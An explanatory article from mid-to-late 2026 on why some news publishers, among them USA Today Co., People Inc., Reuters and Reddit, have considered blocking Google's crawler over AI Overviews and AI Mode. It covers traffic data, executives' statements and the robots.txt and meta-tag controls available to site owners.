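# Publishers and the threat to block Google's crawler over AI answers (July 2026)

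## How do news sites depend on Google Search, and what do AI answers change?

News sites get many of their readers from Google Search. Google copies their pages, mostly without paying for them, and lists the pages in its results with links to the sites. Since 2024 it has also used those copies to write answers, which it places above the links. Readers satisfied with an answer have little reason to visit the site it came from. In July 2026, news reports named USA Today Co., People Inc., Reuters, Politico, The Economist and the discussion site Reddit among the companies reconsidering whether to let Google keep copying their pages.

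### From a page to a click

Google divides Search into crawling, indexing and serving. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, and Google's main one is Googlebot. There is no central register of web pages, so Googlebot finds new ones mostly by following links from pages it already knows, such as links from a newspaper's front page to that morning's articles. It downloads the text, images and video, and runs the page's code in a recent version of Chrome to get roughly what a reader would see. Site owners can block Googlebot, usually with a file called robots.txt.

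Google then analyses the title, text, images and language of each page it has fetched, and the country the page concerns. When several pages have nearly the same content, as when many papers run the same agency report, Google groups them and picks the most representative one to show. It stores this information in its index, a record of the web that it searches instead of the live web when somebody types a query.

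In the last stage, called serving, Google looks for matching pages in the index, ranks them by hundreds of factors and shows a page of links. If the reader clicks a link to a news site, the visit counts as referral traffic, the term for visits that arrive through a link on another site. Google does not accept payment to rank a page higher, and it does not promise to crawl, index or show any page.

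Google also has two other places where news appears. Top Stories is a row of recent headlines with pictures, high on the results page. Discover is a feed of articles that Google shows people on their phones without a search. Shehata (2026), in *Top Stories in AI Overviews*, puts Discover at 70% or more of Google traffic for many of the publishers that work with his company NewzDash, which sells search tracking to newsrooms. So a site can depend heavily on Google but only moderately on searches. Even a paper as well known as The New York Times got 35.5% of its traffic from Google searches, down from 44% three years earlier, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that Abu-Fadel (2026) cites in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*.

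### What a visit earns

Most of the money comes from advertising, subscriptions and affiliate links, and all of these start with somebody arriving on the page.

Advertising is the simplest way for a news site to earn money from search visits. As an invented example, suppose Google shows a link to an article a million times and 3% of those showings end in a click (the click-through rate). The site gets 30,000 visits. If each visit displays four advertisements, and advertisers pay $5 per thousand displays, the article earns $600, or two cents a visit. If the click-through rate halves, the article earns $300, although the newsroom spent just as much on writing it and Google showed the link just as often.

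A subscription is worth far more than two cents, but few visitors buy one, so a paper has to reach many new people to find subscribers. A publisher's head of search, speaking anonymously in Digiday's *Media Briefing*, called Google "a primary driver of reaching new users and potential subscribers". The same person said that existing readers also arrive through Google, since many type the paper's name into the search engine instead of entering its address.

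Product reviews and shopping guides often include affiliate links, which earn the site a commission if a reader follows the link to a shop and buys something. The technology site Android Authority prints a notice about this above its articles, including Kerns's *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (2026).

Google and publishers came to rely on an unwritten exchange. As Digiday describes it, Google gets content for its search results and publishers get traffic they can turn into money. Because there is no contract, Google can change its side without publishers' agreement. When Google launched its AI summaries, its head of Search, Reid (2024), wrote in *Generative AI in Search* that the company would continue to "focus on sending valuable traffic to publishers and creators". This statement of intent doesn't commit Google to any particular amount of traffic.

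### How Google makes an AI answer

AI answers come in two forms. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary results, with some links to sources. Google began showing them to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024. AI Mode is a conversational form of Search that replies with a generated answer instead of a list of links. Google previewed it to testers at the start of March 2025, according to Engadget's *Google is rolling out AI Mode to everyone in the US* (2025), and began releasing it to everyone in the United States on 20 May.

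Both work in much the same way, which Google describes in its guide for website owners. First, a model expands the query into several related ones, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might also search for the best herbicides for lawns, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Google's ordinary ranking systems then retrieve relevant, recent pages from the index for these queries. Next, a model from Google's Gemini family writes a reply from the information in those pages, and Google adds links to some of them as support. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It lets the model use current pages as well as what it learned in training.

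*AI in Search* (Reid, 2025) describes Deep Search, an extended version of AI Mode's fan-out that can run hundreds of searches for one question. The models also improve quickly. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Hydrogen has been the default in AI Mode since 12 November 2026 and also handles the hardest AI Overview questions.

To appear in an AI answer, a page must already be in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a text preview, so the same text that once earned a publisher a place in the list of links now also helps supply the AI answer. Google now offers a setting that keeps a site out of AI answers. Somebody with a bad lawn might once have made three or four searches and seen a new set of links each time. With fan-out, Google runs those searches itself and the person sees one answer.

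### One query, before and after

A reader in London might type "when do the clocks change" into Google in December 2026. Newspapers publish an article on this every spring and autumn because so many people ask. The old results page would have shown a list of links, perhaps a government page followed by several newspapers. The reader would have clicked on a newspaper and found the date, 28 March 2027, somewhere below the headline in an article with advertisements. The publisher would have earned its two cents and had a chance to offer a newsletter.

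On the new page, an AI Overview comes first. It gives the date, adds that the clocks go forward by an hour, and links to a few sources, which may well include the newspaper's article. Googlebot still fetched the article, and Google still indexed and ranked it. But the reader already has the date and closes the page without opening the article.

If the same reader then wondered about New York, the old page required a second search, which returned a second set of links. The new page has a box for follow-up questions that leads into AI Mode. Until recently, this box appeared only after a click on "Show more". In late August 2026, *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses* (Schwartz, 2026) described a test of fuller Overviews with the box already open. Kerns found that some desktop searches were returning these Overviews, which take up space that links used to fill. By 11 November,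 Google was expanding the Overview by default for definition searches, according to *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default* (Schwartz, 2026).

The clocks question is close to a worst case for news sites. In a Pew Research Center study covered by Fortune (2025), 60% of searches beginning with "who", "what", "when" or "why" produced an AI Overview, compared with 8% of searches of one or two words. The share has probably risen since then. Robby Stein, who runs Google's Search product, told The Verge in May 2026 that people who ask a natural-language question will "reliably" see an AI Overview.

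Publishers also had less traffic to lose on one-fact questions than they sometimes imply, because Google had been answering many of them in a box of its own for years before AI Overviews existed. Weather searches are similar. Scrunch's *Surviving the clickpocalypse*, an analysis of searches between February and June 2026, found that only 13% of weather searches led to a publisher's site when no Overview appeared.

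Google defends its AI summaries by pointing to the links inside them. Reid wrote in 2024 that these links get more clicks than the same page would have got as an ordinary listing. That may be true, but publishers as a group can still lose visits, because the claim compares individual links and covers only the few pages Google selects. CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) reports Pew's finding that people clicked a link in the summary just 1% of the time.

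### Why breaking news is different

On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, Google showed live results and Top Stories instead of AI Overviews for election news searches. Clicks to news publishers rose eightfold, and the click-through rate rose from 2.6% to 6.3%, according to *Google Search clicks to news publishers rose 8x on Election Day* (Goodwin, 2026). The absence of Overviews cannot account for all of the increase in clicks, because people were also searching for more news. The click-through rate rose about 2.4 times, so if both figures cover the same links, Google must also have shown those links more than three times as often. Readers clicked through even though the live count on Google's own page was itself an answer, presumably because they also wanted to know who had conceded, what the count meant, and what was still too close to call.

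Publishers have relied on this difference, but it has narrowed. In March 2026, Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* (2026) gave examples of summaries pushing the headlines down the page. In late June, Google started putting the row of headlines inside the summary, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Begins Rollout Of Top Stories Carousel In AI Overviews* (2026). Press Gazette found a Top Stories row inside the AI Overview for the search "funeral director sentencing", with the BBC and The Guardian most visible.

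The table below shows NewzDash's measurements by news category. The first column of figures, from Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026), gives the share of searches that showed an AI Overview. The second, from Shehata, covers only trending-news results in the United States that had a Top Stories row, and gives the share in which Google put that row inside the Overview.

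| News category | Searches with an AI Overview, March 2026 | Top Stories rows inside an AI Overview, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 60.5% | 1.5% |
| Technology | 38.2% | 18.3% |
| Business | 36.6% | 17.5% |
| Entertainment | 24.2% | 35.1% |
| Sports | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| World | 16.9% | 31.8% |
| National | 14.4% | 20.8% |
| Breaking news and major headlines | 5.4% | 11.2% |

Health publishers fare worst because Google summarises most health searches and hardly ever includes Top Stories headlines in the summary. Entertainment and world news searches get fewer summaries, and about a third of their Top Stories rows now appear inside one, where a headline with a picture is much easier to notice than a small source link. Shehata thinks headlines there likely get more clicks than in the old, separate row, but this is unconfirmed, and he has no click data to compare. In the results he tracked,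 Google never showed the row in both places.

### How far AI answers have spread

Google made its largest push into AI search in May 2026. It announced in *A new era for AI Search* that AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users a year after its debut, with queries more than doubling every quarter. It also redesigned the search box to invite longer questions, which are the most likely to produce a summary, and let people everywhere go straight from an AI Overview into a conversation in AI Mode.

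Estimates of how many searches show an AI Overview vary widely. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gave two for July 2026, 43% from Similarweb and 48% from the marketing-software company Semrush, compared with 13% to 20% a year earlier. Xponent21's *AI Overviews Just Hit 75%* (2026) reported much higher figures from a third tracker, Advanced Web Ranking, which found Overviews on 65% of ordinary results and 75% of personalised results in the United States on 31 August. That tracker follows 8,000 chosen search terms, and a list with more questions will produce more Overviews, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure. None of these figures includes AI Mode, where every reply is an AI answer.

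Shopping searches, which bring publishers affiliate income, are no longer safe from AI Overviews. Yudina and Skopec (2026), in *AI Overviews are expanding across commercial intent search [Study]*, tracked more than 600,000 search terms for six months and found that Overviews had grown by 71% on average.

In the most recent broad measurement, by Scrunch, the share of news searches with an AI Overview rose from about one in six in February 2026 to more than four in ten by June. Scrunch sells tools for getting brands into AI answers, and its panel consists of volunteers who already use AI assistants. The share for the general public could therefore be somewhat different, but the panel's makeup is unlikely to explain such a steep rise within it. Earlier figures are now out of date. Press Gazette reported AI Overviews on nearly a quarter of news-related searches in May 2024, the month they launched,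 while Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Overviews Appear In 3.9% Of Trending News Searches, Study Finds* reported a NewzDash study that found them on 3.9% of trending news terms. The two used different lists of searches, so they do not show a fall.

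## Which publishers said they might leave Google Search, and have any left?

In July 2026 the chief executives of USA Today Co. and People Inc. said publicly that they might block Google's crawler, which would eventually remove their sites from ordinary search results as well as from AI answers. Four other companies in the same news reports were considering smaller steps or had only discussed the matter internally. As of early December, there were no reports that a large publisher had blocked the crawler.

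### The July reports

The advertising trade magazine Adweek published the first report on 8 July. *Once Unimaginable, Publishers Are Preparing to Opt Out of Google Search* (2026) described "a handful of influential players" preparing to leave, in an opening quoted by NextDraft's *Life Inhale*. The subheading cited collapsing web traffic and Google's refusal to negotiate. According to PPC Land (2026), a news site about online marketing, Adweek gave USA Today Co.'s timeline for leaving as six to twelve months. It also reported that Beehiiv, a company that hosts newsletters, was letting its writers block Google's crawler.

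Adweek's report also covered Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites and can block crawlers before they reach a page. Cloudflare had announced that from 15 September it would block some crawlers by default on pages with advertisements. Accounts differ on which crawlers. EMARKETER's *Cloudflare pressures Google over AI crawling* says the block applies to any crawler that gathers pages for both search and AI training, which would include Googlebot. PPC Land, like Digiday in July, says it applies to crawlers used for training and for AI agents, and that search crawlers are still allowed. If EMARKETER is right, some websites could drop out of Google without their owners deciding to leave. EMARKETER also says the policy covers existing sites on Cloudflare's free plan as well as new customers, while PPC Land says it covers only new sites. A large, established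 newspaper is unlikely to be in either group, and EMARKETER says site owners can opt out.

The story reached a much wider audience on 21 July, when Bruell reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Google Was a Lifeline for Publishers* that five publishers were evaluating "how, or even if, they will continue to work with Google". Reddit was also reconsidering its arrangement. Bruell linked the companies' frustration to Google's expansion of its AI search features in the preceding months. The six companies differed in what they were considering, and only some had an executive willing to be named.

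| Company | Who described its position | Step under discussion | Would it leave ordinary search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Today Co. | Mike Reed, chief executive | Blocking Google's crawler if search traffic keeps falling | Yes |
| People Inc. | Neil Vogel, chief executive | Blocking Google's crawler entirely | Yes |
| Reuters | Paul Bascobert, president, and the Journal's reporting | Blocking it from the consumer news site | Yes, for that site |
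| Politico | Unnamed people familiar with the matter | Limiting bots' access to free articles | Probably, for those articles |
| The Economist | Josh Muncke, vice president of generative AI | Something short of leaving | No |
| Reddit | Unnamed people familiar with the matter | Ending Google's access for AI use | Not necessarily |

The distinctions became less clear as other sites picked up the report. Search Engine Roundtable's *Large Publishers Strongly Considering Blocking Google Search Completely* (2026) appeared on 23 July and listed the quotations, but its headline fits only the first two rows of the table. Gizmodo's *Major Publishers Are Reportedly Considering a Drastic Step* was more careful. It treated Reddit's possible withdrawal from AI use separately and noted that removing pages from the index would be a much bigger escalation than trying to keep them out of AI Overviews.

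A Google spokesman told the Journal that its AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week" and that Google gives website owners clear controls. Even if that number is right, it may be little comfort to these six companies, because it doesn't show how the clicks are divided among sites or how many there would have been without the AI answers. The Journal explained that the controls let publishers refuse to have Google train its models on their work, but that publishers generally had to accept AI answers if they wanted to appear in ordinary results.

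### The Journal's wrong traffic figures

The Journal's article also included Semrush's estimates of how much Google traffic each publisher had lost. Several of the estimates were wrong, and the Journal published corrected figures on 22 July, a day after the article came out.

TechSpot carries the original, incorrect figures for the fall in visits from Google searches in the United States between June 2025 and June 2026. It reports falls of more than 85% at Business Insider and almost half at USA Today, but the corrected figures are 31% and 18%. The correction also lowered Politico's figure slightly, from 23% to 20%, and raised CNN's from about 25% to 31%.

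The USA Today error matters most here because Reed had tied his threat to the decline in search. A paper that has lost half its Google visits has much less left to give up than one that has lost 18%, so anyone who read only the first version would have thought Reed had less to lose than he did.

The original chart was already circulating in the search industry by the time the Journal issued its correction. PPC Land reports that search consultant Glenn Gabe's post of the chart drew 28,000 views. Marketing companies then used the numbers in advice to clients. For example, *Publishers Are Challenging Google*, a blog post by the agency Direct Agents, repeats the fall of nearly half at USA Today.

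The corrected article can also confuse readers because its text compares June 2025 with June 2026, while its chart uses averages over twelve months. USA Today is down 18% on the first measure and 28% on the second, and Business Insider is down 31% and 43%. In a separate review of that week's news, PPC Land (2026) compared the old 85% figure for Business Insider with the 43% as a sign of how unreliable such measurements are. The criticism is fair, but the comparison mixes the two measures. On the same measure, the correction is from 85% to 31%, so the original error was even larger.

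### USA Today Co.

Reed has gone further than any other executive and come closest to naming a date. USA Today Co. owns USA Today, regional papers such as the Detroit Free Press and The Arizona Republic, and the British publisher Newsquest, so a block across the group would also remove a lot of local news from Google.

"It's time to take a stand and say enough is enough," Reed told the Journal. The company was willing to block Google's access if the downward trend in search continued, and Reed said it had been preparing for a future without revenue from Google traffic. "I wouldn't call it a big decision because we're blocking other crawlers," he said, according to Exploding Topics' *Publishers move to block Google crawlers as AI search surges*. USA Today Co. provides its content to companies with licensing deals and blocks the rest.

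That accurately describes the company's policy, except on Google. In February 2026, according to MarketBeat, Reed said the company was blocking more than 99% of the AI bots that tried to copy its work without a licence, a figure that excludes Google. Google is harder to block because its crawler also puts USA Today in the search engine most people use, unlike bots that only collect text for a chatbot.

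The timetable has also slipped. Six to twelve months from Adweek's report would mean leaving between January and July 2027. On the company's second-quarter results call on 6 August, an analyst asked whether shutting off Google's crawlers was an option. Reed said yes, then added, "I don't know if it's nine months, 12 months, 15 months". Counted from August, that means May to November 2027, about four months later at both ends than the range reported four weeks earlier. PPC Land (2026), reporting on the call, described the new range as bringing the threat closer to a scheduled decision. That reading seems too strong, since Reed began the estimate with "I don't know".

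On the same call, Reed said he would prefer to negotiate a fair licensing deal with Google and stay in both ordinary results and AI answers. If the company had to block Google's crawler first to get a deal, it would. He is using the threat of leaving to press Google to pay.

It is less clear from its executives' comments that day whether the company could bear to leave. Reed called the revenue from search small and described many of the visitors as "one and done". But Kristin Roberts, who runs the company's US media business, told the same analysts that its World Cup coverage had drawn 97 million page views and that nearly 65% of that traffic, or around 63 million views, came from search. Some of those readers might have come to the site anyway, but surely not most.

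Meanwhile, the company's search staff were trying to expand its presence in Google's results. Zack Zerndt, its director of search product, told Digiday earlier in the summer that other publishers were "pulling out in certain areas" and that his team was looking for places in the search results that USA Today could fill. It is sensible to prepare for both outcomes, but this work suggests the company had not decided to leave. After the August results, Digiday reported that USA Today Co. was also hiring for a new audience team of 23 to 30 people, which would be useful with or without Google.

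The traffic had steadied by the third-quarter results, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026) dates to 5 November. According to Griffin's *What USA Today (TDAY) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026), Reed said that search traffic was lower than a year earlier in both the second and third quarters, but had not fallen further from one quarter to the next. The company's monthly audience rose from 158 million to 161 million visitors. Griffin's summary gives no new date for a block and doesn't mention Google's crawler.

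In July, Reed made blocking Google's crawler conditional on search traffic continuing to decline. Search traffic is still lower than a year earlier, but it has stopped falling from quarter to quarter, at least for now. Reed does not seem to have said which comparison he meant, so he remains free to block the crawler or not. He told investors to expect one or possibly two AI licensing agreements before the end of the year, but admitted that such deals had slowed across the industry. Griffin does not report who the other parties are, so Google may not be one of them.

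USA Today Co. is also suing Google over its advertising technology, a separate dispute from the one about AI answers. 24/7 Wall St. gives the trial date as 5 April 2027, about a month before the start of Reed's range.

### People Inc.

People Inc. publishes People, Better Homes & Gardens, Travel + Leisure and the recipe site Allrecipes. Vogel had criticized Google well before the July reports, telling a panel in September 2025 that some AI companies behaved well and that "the worst guy is Google", according to Fortune (2025).

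In July 2026 he made the bluntest statement of any publisher, telling the Journal, "Turning them off and blocking them entirely is 100% on the table." He had some reason to sound confident, because Google supplied 25% of People Inc.'s traffic in the first quarter of the year, down from more than half two years earlier.

Within weeks Vogel explained why it would not happen yet. Digiday's *People Inc. CEO* reports that he told investors on the earnings call for the second quarter of 2026 that turning off Google's AI would also mean turning off search. The company was nearly at the point where search no longer mattered much to its value, he said, but "we're not there yet. So, we're clearly not turning this off now." Google's share had fallen to 21% by then. The call almost certainly came after his threat, because the Journal was still using the first-quarter share on 21 July.

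The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can consider an option for years without taking it. Still, investors got a much more cautious version than newspaper readers did. Vogel told them the company was not on "a high horse trying to make a point" and only wanted a fair economic deal for its content, which is also what Reed wants.

PPC Land's weekly review argues that People Inc. made its threat credible by first spending two years on events, social media and apps to reduce its dependence on Google. The company does earn more money outside its websites than it used to, which partly supports this. But Google's share of its web traffic seems to have shrunk mostly because Google is sending fewer people. Digiday reports that visits to its main brands fell by 22% in a year and that traffic from Google search fell by 40%. For every 100 visits a year earlier, about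 27 came from Google and 73 from elsewhere. Those numbers would now be about 16 and 62. If the figures all cover the same visits, People Inc. has not replaced its lost Google readers with other readers on its sites, because visits from elsewhere also fell, though more slowly.

At 21%, People Inc. is about as dependent on Google as a typical large American publisher. Kint (2026), in *Forget it. Publishers can’t leave Google. That’s a problem*, writes that unpaid search results bring about 23% of visits to a representative group of members of Digital Content Next, the publishers' trade body that he runs. More than 90% of those search visits come from Google, so Google accounts for roughly 21% of all visits. People Inc. differs mainly in that its chief executive talks about leaving.

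The decline has continued since. Rijo (2026), in *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions as Google AI Overviews*, reports that visits to the main brands were down 26% in the third quarter, while licensing revenue rose 49% to $52.7 million. Both changes bring Vogel closer to the point he described to investors, when search would no longer matter enough for People Inc. to stay in Google Search.

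People Inc. also seems not to have taken the much milder step of using Google-Extended. Publishers can add this label to robots.txt to refuse certain AI uses, such as training Google's Gemini models, without taking their sites out of Search. It doesn't keep pages out of AI answers, so it would not have solved Vogel's main problem. But Exploding Topics lists the BBC, The New York Times, CNN, USA Today and Reuters among the publishers using it in the summer of 2026, and lists People as not using it. This is odd, given how Vogel talks about Google and that People Inc. already blocks other AI companies' bots unless it has approved them.

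### Reuters, Politico, The Economist and Reddit

Reuters is better placed to leave than most publishers, because it earns much of its money by selling news and other services to businesses and was considering a block only for its consumer news product. "We are certainly looking at the economic trade-offs between search and AI summaries," Bascobert told the Journal. Phil Andraos, who runs Reuters' digital business, made the decision sound routine when he spoke to Digiday at the end of July. He said the company was "continuously evaluating this trade-off", as it does with any bot, and that publishers who rely heavily on search would see more value in allowing Google's crawler.

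Reuters already blocks many crawlers other than Google's. Search Engine Journal reports that in May 2026 both Reuters and Time began blocking all AI bots except those on an approved list. Reuters said it had lost no traffic from the change and was spending less on serving bots. The blocks are imperfect, but they slow down scrapers and make copying more expensive, which is meant to push AI companies to pay. According to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*, Reuters has licensing agreements with Microsoft and Meta. Its experience doesn't show that blocking Google would be painless, because it kept getting visits from Google while it blocked the other bots. Exploding Topics lists Reuters as still only considering a block on Googlebot.

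Time restricts bots, but it is also trying to make money from the ones it lets in. It helps advertisers place text ads that human readers never see but that AI crawlers might pick up and repeat. Mark Howard, its chief operating officer, told the Journal that "there are now two audiences", people and bots. The ads only work if crawlers can reach them, so Time has a reason to keep letting Google's in.

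The evidence is thinnest for Politico, since no executive spoke for it. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that employees had discussed limiting access to free articles for Google and other bots. One idea was a registration wall, which would keep crawlers out of those articles without singling out Google but would also require every casual reader to log in. Nothing in the July reports suggests that Politico or its German owner, Axel Springer, had decided to do this.

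The Economist should probably not be on lists of publishers threatening to leave. Muncke told the Journal that the question had been "should we do this", but added that leaving Google entirely was not part of the discussion. He seems to have been talking about a narrower choice. Exploding Topics reports that The Economist was looking into the opt-out that a British regulator had ordered Google to provide, which removes a site from AI answers but keeps it in ordinary results. Muncke explained the decision to stay by saying, "Traffic can be choppy and declining, but traffic is still traffic."

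Reddit is a different case because its users write its content and Google already pays for it, under a 2024 contract worth about $60 million a year. The people who spoke to the Journal said that Reddit had discussed ending Google's access for AI use. They did not say that it planned to leave Search, where its discussions appear prominently. The contract was due to end soon and the two companies were negotiating a renewal. A supplier in that position would be expected to make it known that it might not renew.

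Reddit has one advantage over the publishers because it has blocked search engines before. PPC Land notes that the 2024 arrangement left Google with effectively exclusive access to recent Reddit posts, while other search engines were blocked. Reddit had less to lose by blocking those engines because they were much smaller than Google, but the decision shows that it is willing to refuse a crawler when it sees a commercial reason.

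Reddit said little in public. It told CNBC that it was approaching the talks "just like any business should", according to EMARKETER's *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal*. Its shares fell about 9% between the Wednesday and Friday after the Journal's report. EMARKETER suggests that investors doubted whether Reddit could replace the guaranteed income. They may also have worried about losing visitors from Google if the relationship worsened.

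### Has any publisher blocked Googlebot?

No large publisher has left Google Search, as far as anyone has reported. Digiday wrote on 30 July that none of the publishers considering a block had gone ahead with one. Exploding Topics found that none of the eight well-known outlets it compared that summer was blocking Googlebot, although six were using Google-Extended. Neither USA Today Co. nor People Inc. appears to have announced a block with its November results.

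The lack of news about a famous newspaper blocking Googlebot is reasonably good evidence that none has. Such a block would normally appear in the site's robots.txt file, which anyone can read. Search consultants check these files all the time, and the first famous newspaper to block Googlebot would be a big story in their trade. But if a Beehiiv newsletter blocked Google, probably only its subscribers would notice, so some small publishers may well have left already.

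Publishers speaking anonymously told Digiday why they stay in Google Search. An executive at a company with many titles said they would cut Google off tomorrow if it were up to them, but that doing so was not worth the risks. An executive at a single-title company said it still got a good amount of traffic from Google and was in no position to leave. The head of search at another publisher called leaving "an absolute last resort".

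Leaving first is also particularly unattractive. PPC Land's weekly review points out that a publisher that leaves loses its Google traffic immediately, while Google loses one source among millions. Rivals then pick up some of the publisher's readers, and Zerndt's plans at USA Today suggest that at least one rival is ready to do so. Google would find it much harder to ignore a group of large publishers leaving together, but competitors who agree to leave together risk breaking antitrust law.

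Kint has been the most dismissive. "It ain't happening," he wrote on 27 August, adding that no investor would fund "a martyr" to try it. After giving the 23% figure for search traffic, he challenged readers to "show me the CEO or CFO who will voluntarily turn that off."

Kint would have a reason to play down publishers' threats to leave even if he took them seriously. Several publishers are suing Google, arguing that it forces them to supply its AI answers because they cannot afford to leave Search. Kint supports that argument and complains that Google's defence relies on the idea that publishers are free to go. Every time a chief executive says that leaving is possible, it slightly strengthens that defence. Kint's traffic figure deserves more trust than his certainty, and it fits with what Vogel told his own investors.

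By early December, Digiday was reporting that publishers were studying new data from Google on clicks from AI answers, partly to decide whether to take the smaller step of using the AI opt-out and staying in Search.

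## Why does blocking Google's crawler remove a site from ordinary search too?

Googlebot makes one copy of a page, and Google uses that copy both to list the page in ordinary results and to write AI answers. If a site blocks Googlebot, Google has no text to rank, preview or summarise. Google offers several narrower controls, but until 2026 none let a publisher leave AI answers without losing something in ordinary results.

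### One copy, several uses

Google's crawling system serves many products besides Search, including Shopping, News, Gemini and the advertising service AdSense, according to Google's *Changelog* for its crawling documentation. Google says it may reuse its copy of a page to avoid fetching the page again. This also slightly reduces the load on publishers' servers.

A robots.txt rule against Googlebot covers Search and all its features, as well as Google Images, Google Video, Google News and Discover, according to Google's list of its crawlers. Losing Discover could hurt more than losing search results, since Discover supplies most of the Google traffic at many of the publishers Shehata works with. Engadget's *Online publishers face a dilemma* quotes Kyle Wiens, who runs the repair site iFixit, as saying in August 2024 that he could block Anthropic's crawler without harm, but "if I block Googlebot,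 we lose traffic and customers."

Although Google uses the same crawled copy of an article for ordinary results and AI answers, it doesn't have to make one permission cover both. It already offers a separate permission for Google News. Googlebot fetches the pages, but publishers can keep them out of Google News by blocking Googlebot-News, a robots.txt label with no crawler of its own.

Google's justification, in *AI features and your website*, is that AI is "integral to how Search functions". This is partly right, since AI also helps Google interpret queries and rank ordinary links. But listing a page and writing an AI answer from it are separate steps, and Google could ask for permission at the second, as it has begun to do with the AI opt-out.

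### Why refusing Google-Extended leaves a site in AI Overviews

This short robots.txt file refuses Google-Extended and admits Googlebot:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /
```

The slash stands for every page on the site. The first two lines restrict what Google may do with an article after Googlebot has fetched it as usual. No crawler called Google-Extended ever visits a site, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Google-Extended*, although Engadget wrote in 2024 that Gemini had a separate crawler. The last two lines are optional here, because Googlebot may fetch anything that a site hasn't refused.

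The label covers the training of future Gemini models. It also covers grounding, Google's name for giving a model pages from the index while it writes a reply, but only in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's service for software developers. AI Overviews and AI Mode also ground their replies in the index, but Google treats them as part of Search, where the Googlebot rule applies.

With this file in place, Google could not use a newspaper's article to ground a reply in the Gemini app, but it could still use the article to answer the same question in AI Mode, which also runs on a Gemini model. Rijo reports that BuzzStream, which makes public-relations software, found that AI services still cited 92.3% of the leading news sites that block Google-Extended. That figure combines ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode, so the share for Google's AI answers alone could be lower.

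In December 2025, BuzzStream found that 46% of 100 leading British and American news sites blocked Google-Extended, while 62% blocked OpenAI's training crawler. Among American sites, 58% blocked Google-Extended, compared with 29% of British sites. Google says that blocking Google-Extended does not affect search ranking, but some of the publishers that still allow it may not trust that assurance. Others may see little point in blocking it because doing so does not affect AI Overviews.

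It has been less clear whether Google-Extended covers the training of the models behind AI answers. In May 2025, Eli Collins of Google DeepMind testified in the US government's antitrust case over Google Search that Google's search division could still train models for Search on pages whose owners had opted out, Bloomberg reported. Google now tells site owners, in its help page *Search generative AI control*, to use Google-Extended to limit training of those models, so Google-Extended seems to cover more than it did. However, it doesn't apply retroactively. According to Rijo, Google told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that it could not feasibly remove content it had already added to its search AI models, and the regulator's June 2026 decision doesn't require it to.

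### Controls on the page itself

Publishers can also put instructions in a page's code, or in the header that a server sends with the page. Googlebot has to fetch the page to read them.

The strongest control is noindex, which stops Google from showing the page in search results. Google recommends it to site owners who want to leave Search completely.

A page with nosnippet stays in ordinary results but has no text under its headline. The tag also prevents Google from using the page as "a direct input" for AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications*. Before the AI opt-out, this was the closest a publisher could get to staying in Search without supplying AI answers, but its headline had to compete without a description against rivals' headlines that had one. Google told Engadget in 2024 that using nosnippet on a whole article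 would also keep it out of Discover, though the current specification describes only the loss of the preview there.

The max-snippet setting lets a publisher limit how many characters appear in the preview, and the same limit applies to what AI answers may use as direct input. Setting it to zero has the same effect as nosnippet. A newspaper might allow 150 characters, which is enough for a one-sentence description but leaves a model little to summarise. The limit does not apply where a publisher has separately given Google wider permission, for example in a licensing deal.

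The last of these controls, data-nosnippet, applies to a passage instead of a whole page. A recipe site could use it to withhold the cooking method but leave the introduction available for the preview. The site would also have to check its structured data, the labelled information that sites add for search engines, because Google can still use that data even inside a withheld passage.

None of these controls stops Google from reading the full text to rank the page. In January 2026, Google said it was exploring a specific opt-out for AI features. Search Engine Journal judged at the time that none of Google's existing controls cleanly separated those features from traditional results.

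### Refusing Googlebot at the server

A robots.txt rule is only a request. Googlebot obeys it, but other crawlers might not, as Google warns in its *Introduction to robots.txt*. A publisher can enforce the rule by having its server send the crawler an error code instead of the page.

If the server returns the code 403 ("forbidden"), Google treats the page as if it did not exist and removes it from the index, according to Google's guide to server response codes. Other codes in the 400s have the same effect, except 429 ("too many requests"), which Google treats like the codes in the 500s that indicate a server problem. In those cases, Googlebot slows down, and Google keeps the pages in its index for a while before dropping them.

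Errors in serving robots.txt can accidentally cancel a publisher's rules or remove its site from search. If the server returns a 403 for that file, Google behaves as if the site had no robots.txt (Google, 2023). If the server returns a 500 or 503 for long enough, Google removes the whole site from its results, even if Googlebot can still reach every article. Search Engine Roundtable's *500/503 HTTP Status Code On Robots.txt Can Remove Your Site From Google* reports a Google employee's view that crawling everything would be more harmful when Google can't tell what the owner has forbidden.

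A login page also keeps Googlebot out by default, but publishers can let Google read subscriber articles while still requiring human visitors to log in. The registration wall Politico discussed would therefore block Google from its articles only if Politico didn't grant that access.

The table compares the controls. "Not covered" means that Google does not present the control as a way to limit training.

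| Control | Crawling | Ordinary listing | Preview text | AI answers | Training of Google's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule against Googlebot | Stops | Disappears over time, but a bare link may remain | None | Excluded | No new copies from Googlebot |
| robots.txt rule against Google-Extended | Continues | Unchanged | Unchanged | Still eligible | Refuses future Gemini training |
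| noindex | Continues | Removed | None | Excluded | Not covered |
| nosnippet | Continues | Stays | None | Page excluded as direct input | Not covered |
| max-snippet | Continues | Stays | Limited to the chosen length | Direct input limited to the same length | Not covered |
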